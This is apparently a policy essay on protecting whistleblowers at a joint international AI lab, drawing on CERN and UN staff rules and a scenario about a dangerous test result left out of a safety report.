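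Baker and colleagues would let staff see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the inspectors. They would also have staff meet inspectors regularly in person, which makes whistleblowers harder to suppress, and might add anonymous channels or financial rewards. Showing staff what inspectors were told would suit a joint lab well, because researchers need to read a report to notice that a result is missing from it.

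*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests guaranteeing whistleblowers asylum and giving them reporting channels that withstand intense state surveillance. Inspectors would also interview staff on neutral ground, with guarantees of safety. The paper rates both whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year.

Whistleblowers may struggle to get asylum, because refugee law protects people who face persecution for reasons such as their religion or political opinion, and a government could reply that it was only prosecuting a leak. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledges that a further agreement may be needed before AI whistleblowing is legally recognized as a ground of persecution. Other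 drafts cover testimony and whistleblowing only briefly. *Article IX*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists interviews with researchers as one possible way to verify a research ban, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* includes whistleblower protections.

These verification proposals are mostly written for cases in which outside inspectors face a company or state with something to hide. In a joint lab, a researcher's own manager could be hiding a result, and the government that benefits could be one of the lab's owners.

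### CERN's staff rules

CERN employs some of its personnel and hosts others as "associates", who normally keep a link to a university, employer or funding body at home. Under CERN's *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2007), as updated to September 2016, employees, but not associates, owe CERN loyalty and may not seek or accept instructions from any government. An AI lab that copied this structure could be staffed largely by researchers who were free to take instructions from a government.

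Everyone at CERN, including associates, needs the Director-General's written permission before answering a court or public authority about how the organization works. The Director-General can refuse only if CERN's interests or proper functioning require it. Because the obligation never expires, a similar rule at a joint AI lab would give a researcher good grounds not to answer her own government's questions after she went home, but the lab could also use it to keep her from speaking to a national inquiry.

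CERN's compensation rules are more generous. It must compensate current and former personnel for work-related harm if they did not cause it deliberately or through serious negligence and cannot get redress from whoever caused it. It may also protect their families against harm resulting from their link with CERN.

CERN's *Principles and Procedures Governing Investigation of Fraud* (2013) obliges anyone working at or for CERN to cooperate with a fraud investigation, and forbids retaliation for taking part. Staff do not need a supervisor's permission to answer, according to CERN's *Internal Investigations*. But if an associate refuses to cooperate, the head of human resources can tell the associate's home institution. The Director-General can also send that institution the findings against an associate suspected of fraud. If the home institution were a government ministry, either step would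 bring the case to the government's attention.

Those rules cover only fraud. CERN adopted a general whistleblowing policy in February 2025, and CERN's *Whistleblowing* now refers reports of every kind of misconduct to a newer circular. According to CERN's *Whistle-blowing*, people can seek help if they suffer for "actual or perceived cooperation with an investigation". This protection is worth copying because it also covers someone whom a manager punishes in the mistaken belief that they cooperated. However, people seeking help have to take their complaint to the head of human resources, who is part of management.

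CERN is a poor precedent for handling secrets. Its founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results, while a lab that tested whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would have to keep many results confidential.

### A result missing from a safety report

Suppose a joint lab adopts the UN's rules instead. A researcher is there on secondment from her country's technology ministry until 31 October. On 1 March she reads the safety report the lab has just sent to its member states. It omits a test she and five colleagues ran, in which the model broke into a copy of a power grid's control system. Her supervisor, who comes from the same country, says the test was badly designed. Their government wants training to continue, and the result might persuade other member states to vote for a pause.

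If the ministry lends her to the lab without charge, the UN's misconduct instruction does not apply to her, and the UN's retaliation policy does not list people in her position among those it covers. She would have no duty to testify and no protection if she did. Suppose instead that the lab pays her and both rules apply.

The UN policy also may not cover her concern. If her supervisor sincerely thinks the test was flawed, she only disagrees with him, and the policy does not protect disagreement. To qualify for protection, she has to report misconduct, which means accusing him of hiding the result. She may not have enough evidence for that, and if she spends a month looking for more, she may breach her own duty to report. She also commented on an early draft of the report, so investigators may ask why she didn't object then.

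She goes to the oversight office on 15 March. The office can pass the case back to her head of department. If it interviews her, she attends alone and gets no copy of her statement. Only six people ran the test, so the supervisor has few suspects. The test also used details of real grid equipment that her government had classified. If she describes them to investigators from other countries, her government can argue that she disclosed national secrets and acted outside her official role.

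In May the supervisor phones a friend at the ministry. The lab's confidentiality rules forbid the call, but she cannot prove he made it. On 1 June the ministry tells her that it will not extend her secondment and has abolished her old post in a reorganization.

She applies to the lab's ethics office the same day. The office has little basis for acting, because the harm came from the ministry. She could claim that the supervisor had recommended it, if she could prove that the call took place. Even if the ethics office accepted her claim on 1 July, the UN's time limits would give investigators until 29 October, two days before her contract ends, and the head of the lab until 28 December. Under the Yakimetz ruling, the lab could not extend her secondment without her government's agreement.

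The lab's rules do not protect her at home, where she has no post to return to and the ministry can withdraw her security clearance.

### What the lab could change by itself

Eight rules would address most of these weaknesses. Some have been in use for decades in other settings.

| Rule | Closest precedent | How far tested |
|---|---|---|
| Protect technical concerns raised in good faith | The US nuclear regulator's procedure for dissenting staff | In national bodies |
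| Use immunity in the lab's own discipline | *Garrity*; the FAA's waiver for pilots | In national law, for other penalties |
| Routine interviews of all staff | Regular meetings with inspectors, as Baker and colleagues propose | Untried for this purpose |
| Cover contractors and secondees | CERN's fraud rules | In use |
| Appeal outside the lab | ILOAT | In use, but slow |
| A post or pay after secondment | CERN's compensation rule | Partly |
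| Treaty promise not to punish testimony | A UN treaty on visits to prisons | In another field |
| Cleared channel for secret material | US inspectors general | In national governments |

The first change would let the researcher raise the problem without accusing anyone. The lab would protect any honest, specific, written concern about how it had tested a model or reported the risks, even if she turned out to be wrong and nobody had broken a rule. It would attach her note and her supervisor's answer to the safety report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar procedure, in which staff can file a "differing professional opinion" for a panel to review.

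This would take up reviewers' time and make reports longer. Managers would also object that anyone who expected a bad appraisal could file a concern first and become hard to criticize. The reversed burden of proof already deals with most such cases, if the manager recorded the poor work beforehand.

Use immunity would let her explain her comments on the early draft. The secondment agreement should also bind the ministry to that immunity, so that the ministry could not punish her for the same admissions. The supervisor might confess under the same immunity, so investigators should copy the drafts and test logs before they interview anyone.

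**Routine interviews.** Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model implies that if everyone is interviewed, no one can infer anything about a researcher from the fact that they had an interview. The lab could interview all its staff every three months, for the same length of time and with the same questions about missing results and pressure to change results.

The interviews would require few interviewers and little staff time. By Baker and colleagues' count, Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models. A lab of that size would need 2,116 interviews a year, or four per person. A pair of interviewers who did four a day for 200 days would complete 800, so three pairs would be enough. If each interview took an hour, each staff member would spend about four hours a year being interviewed.

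Routine interviews hide who spoke, but the lab's follow-up questions can reveal what it learned. If the lab suddenly asks about the grid test, the supervisor will suspect the six people who ran it. The lab could reduce this risk by repeating a random selection of tests after each round of interviews and including the grid test among them. Routine interviews would also be less effective if AI did more of the research and fewer people saw each result. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train AI systems working as engineers to report violations. Someone could remove that training, but that person would become another potential witness.

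**Contractors and secondees.** CERN's fraud rules impose the same duty to cooperate, and the same ban on retaliation, on everyone who works there. Enforcing such rules against contractors and secondees is harder, because an organization cannot dismiss another employer's staff. But the lab controls access to its buildings and computers, so it could make everyone sign the same undertaking before getting a pass, and withdraw the pass from anyone who broke it. The undertaking should include a promise to take no instructions from any government, which CERN requires only of employees. Some ministries might refuse to lend people on those terms, which would deprive the lab of some expertise but show it which ministries expected to give orders.

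CERN staff can already appeal to an outside tribunal, ILOAT, but few complainants win. Evrard and Salomon (2025), in *CERN's internal justice system and its reform*, a presentation for the CERN Staff Association, count 254 internal appeals from 2014 to 2023, of which four succeeded. Even without 2020, when staff filed 198 of them, the success rate was about 7%. At ILOAT, three of 102 complaints succeeded. Some people withdrew their cases after confidential settlements, so these figures understate how many got something. Evrard and Salomon also point out that complainants, unlike CERN, don't have professional lawyers.

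The delays would matter even more to someone with eight months left. An internal appeal at CERN can take six to 12 months. According to CERN's *2024 Annual Report*, ILOAT ruled in July 2024 on a complaint from April 2020 about CERN's refusal to give someone an indefinite contract. In a harassment case the same year, it found flaws in CERN's investigation and awarded damages, but did not order a new investigation.

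A joint lab would need an outside judge who could order it, within two weeks, to keep a witness on the payroll while her case continued. The judge should also be able to consult technical experts, hear former staff and pay for the complainant's lawyer. CERN has planned some of this, including outside chairs for its internal boards and access to internal appeals for former personnel. Member states would probably object to outside judges reading secret files, but the judge could work with cleared experts and rule only on the witness's employment, leaving the member states to decide whether to continue training AI models.

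The lab also needs someone to investigate complaints about its director and its own investigators. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, handles complaints about its oversight unit and its elected officials under separate procedures approved by its governing council, according to its *Policy for Reporting Misconduct and Protection Against Retaliation* (2025).

### What governments would have to agree to

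The researcher probably fears most what will happen after 31 October. The lab could guarantee two years' pay to any secondee who did not get a comparable post at home. It should not ask whether the secondee had testified. If only witnesses could claim the money, making a claim would reveal that the researcher had testified, and she would also have to prove why the ministry had abolished her post.

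If 50 secondees went home each year and five found no comparable post, guaranteeing those five two years' pay at $200,000 a year each would cost $2 million annually, far less than training a frontier model. But ministries might stop keeping posts open if they knew the lab would pay. Each government could instead deposit the two years' pay when it sent someone, and get it back once that person had spent two years in a suitable job after returning. Poorer countries might then send fewer people unless richer members paid their deposits.

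Functional immunity would not stop a state from revoking a researcher's security clearance or passport because she testified. The lab's founding treaty could forbid member states to punish anyone in any way for testifying, including by putting pressure on relatives. Article 15 of the Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, under which international inspectors visit prisons, is a good model. It forbids officials to punish anyone for giving the inspectors information, "whether true or false".

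States would most strongly resist rules on security clearances, because they regard clearances as their own decision. The treaty could leave them that decision but require a government to forfeit its deposit if it withdrew a returning secondee's clearance within two years, whatever its reasons. A government would sometimes lose its deposit over a justified withdrawal, but no outsider would have to examine its secrets.

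As a last resort, the treaty could offer a witness asylum. Another member state would agree in advance to admit her and her family without first requiring her to prove persecution. This might save her from prison, but she would lose her home and most of her career in her own country. Asylum would also help little if the lab were in that country, since she might not be able to leave.

The staff member needs somewhere to report the grid result without committing a crime. The lab could have a small office whose staff held clearances from several member states and could receive complete test files. She should be able to choose an officer from a country other than her own. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. The lab's office could then tell the member states about the result without naming her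 or describing the grid equipment.

The treaty would have to state that a report to this office is not a leak, because agreements on AI may punish leaks severely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, for example, provides for criminal penalties. Before they lent classified data to the lab, governments would also need to agree that the office could see it. Some would refuse and keep their data out of the tests, which might make the tests less realistic. The office would be an obvious target for spies because it would hold several countries' secrets.

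### Guarded colleagues, abuse and determined governments

A strict duty to testify could make researchers less open with each other. Safety work depends on people voicing half-formed doubts, and they may stop if every colleague has to repeat those doubts to an interviewer. The European Commission argues for a duty on the grounds that a mere right to report serious irregularities would imply a right to keep quiet about them, and Renouveau et Démocratie endorses this argument. It is persuasive for a falsified result but much less so for a worry someone mentions over lunch. The lab could oblige staff to report deliberate concealment and to answer questions about tests, results and instructions, while leaving them free to decide whether to pass on doubts and opinions. Investigators would sometimes find it hard to tell the difference, but the duty would cover most of what they needed.

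Staff would have little to gain from abusing these rules if the lab only kept them in the position they would otherwise have had. This is a reason to leave out the financial rewards that Baker and colleagues mention. Such rewards might produce more reports, but the supervisor could tell the other member states that the researcher had spoken for money.

A government has more to gain from abusing the process for raising concerns than an individual does. It could tell its secondees to raise repeated concerns to slow down the lab while a national project caught up. The lab can limit the damage by responding to each concern with disclosure and a quick review, but not an automatic pause. It would still have to take each concern seriously, because the same secondees might also find a real problem.

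No staff rule can stop a government that will accept any consequence for breaking it. The US sanctions on the International Criminal Court's judges show how much harm a powerful state can do from outside. A joint lab would depend on its most powerful members for money, chips and electricity. A treaty could let the other members cut off an offending state's access to the lab's models, a sanction the UN lacks, but they would hesitate to use it against the country that hosted the data centres.

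The lab can do more by never depending on a single witness. It could require people from at least two countries to approve any decision to leave out a test result, so the supervisor could not have removed this one with only a compatriot's agreement. It could also send test logs automatically to the oversight office, which would have noticed the gap without her. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator may confine a secret to a small group of carefully vetted people, and both measures would make that harder. These measures matter most for researchers whose parents or children live under a government that punishes relatives. The lab cannot make testimony safe for these researchers, so it should arrange for someone else to see the same results.
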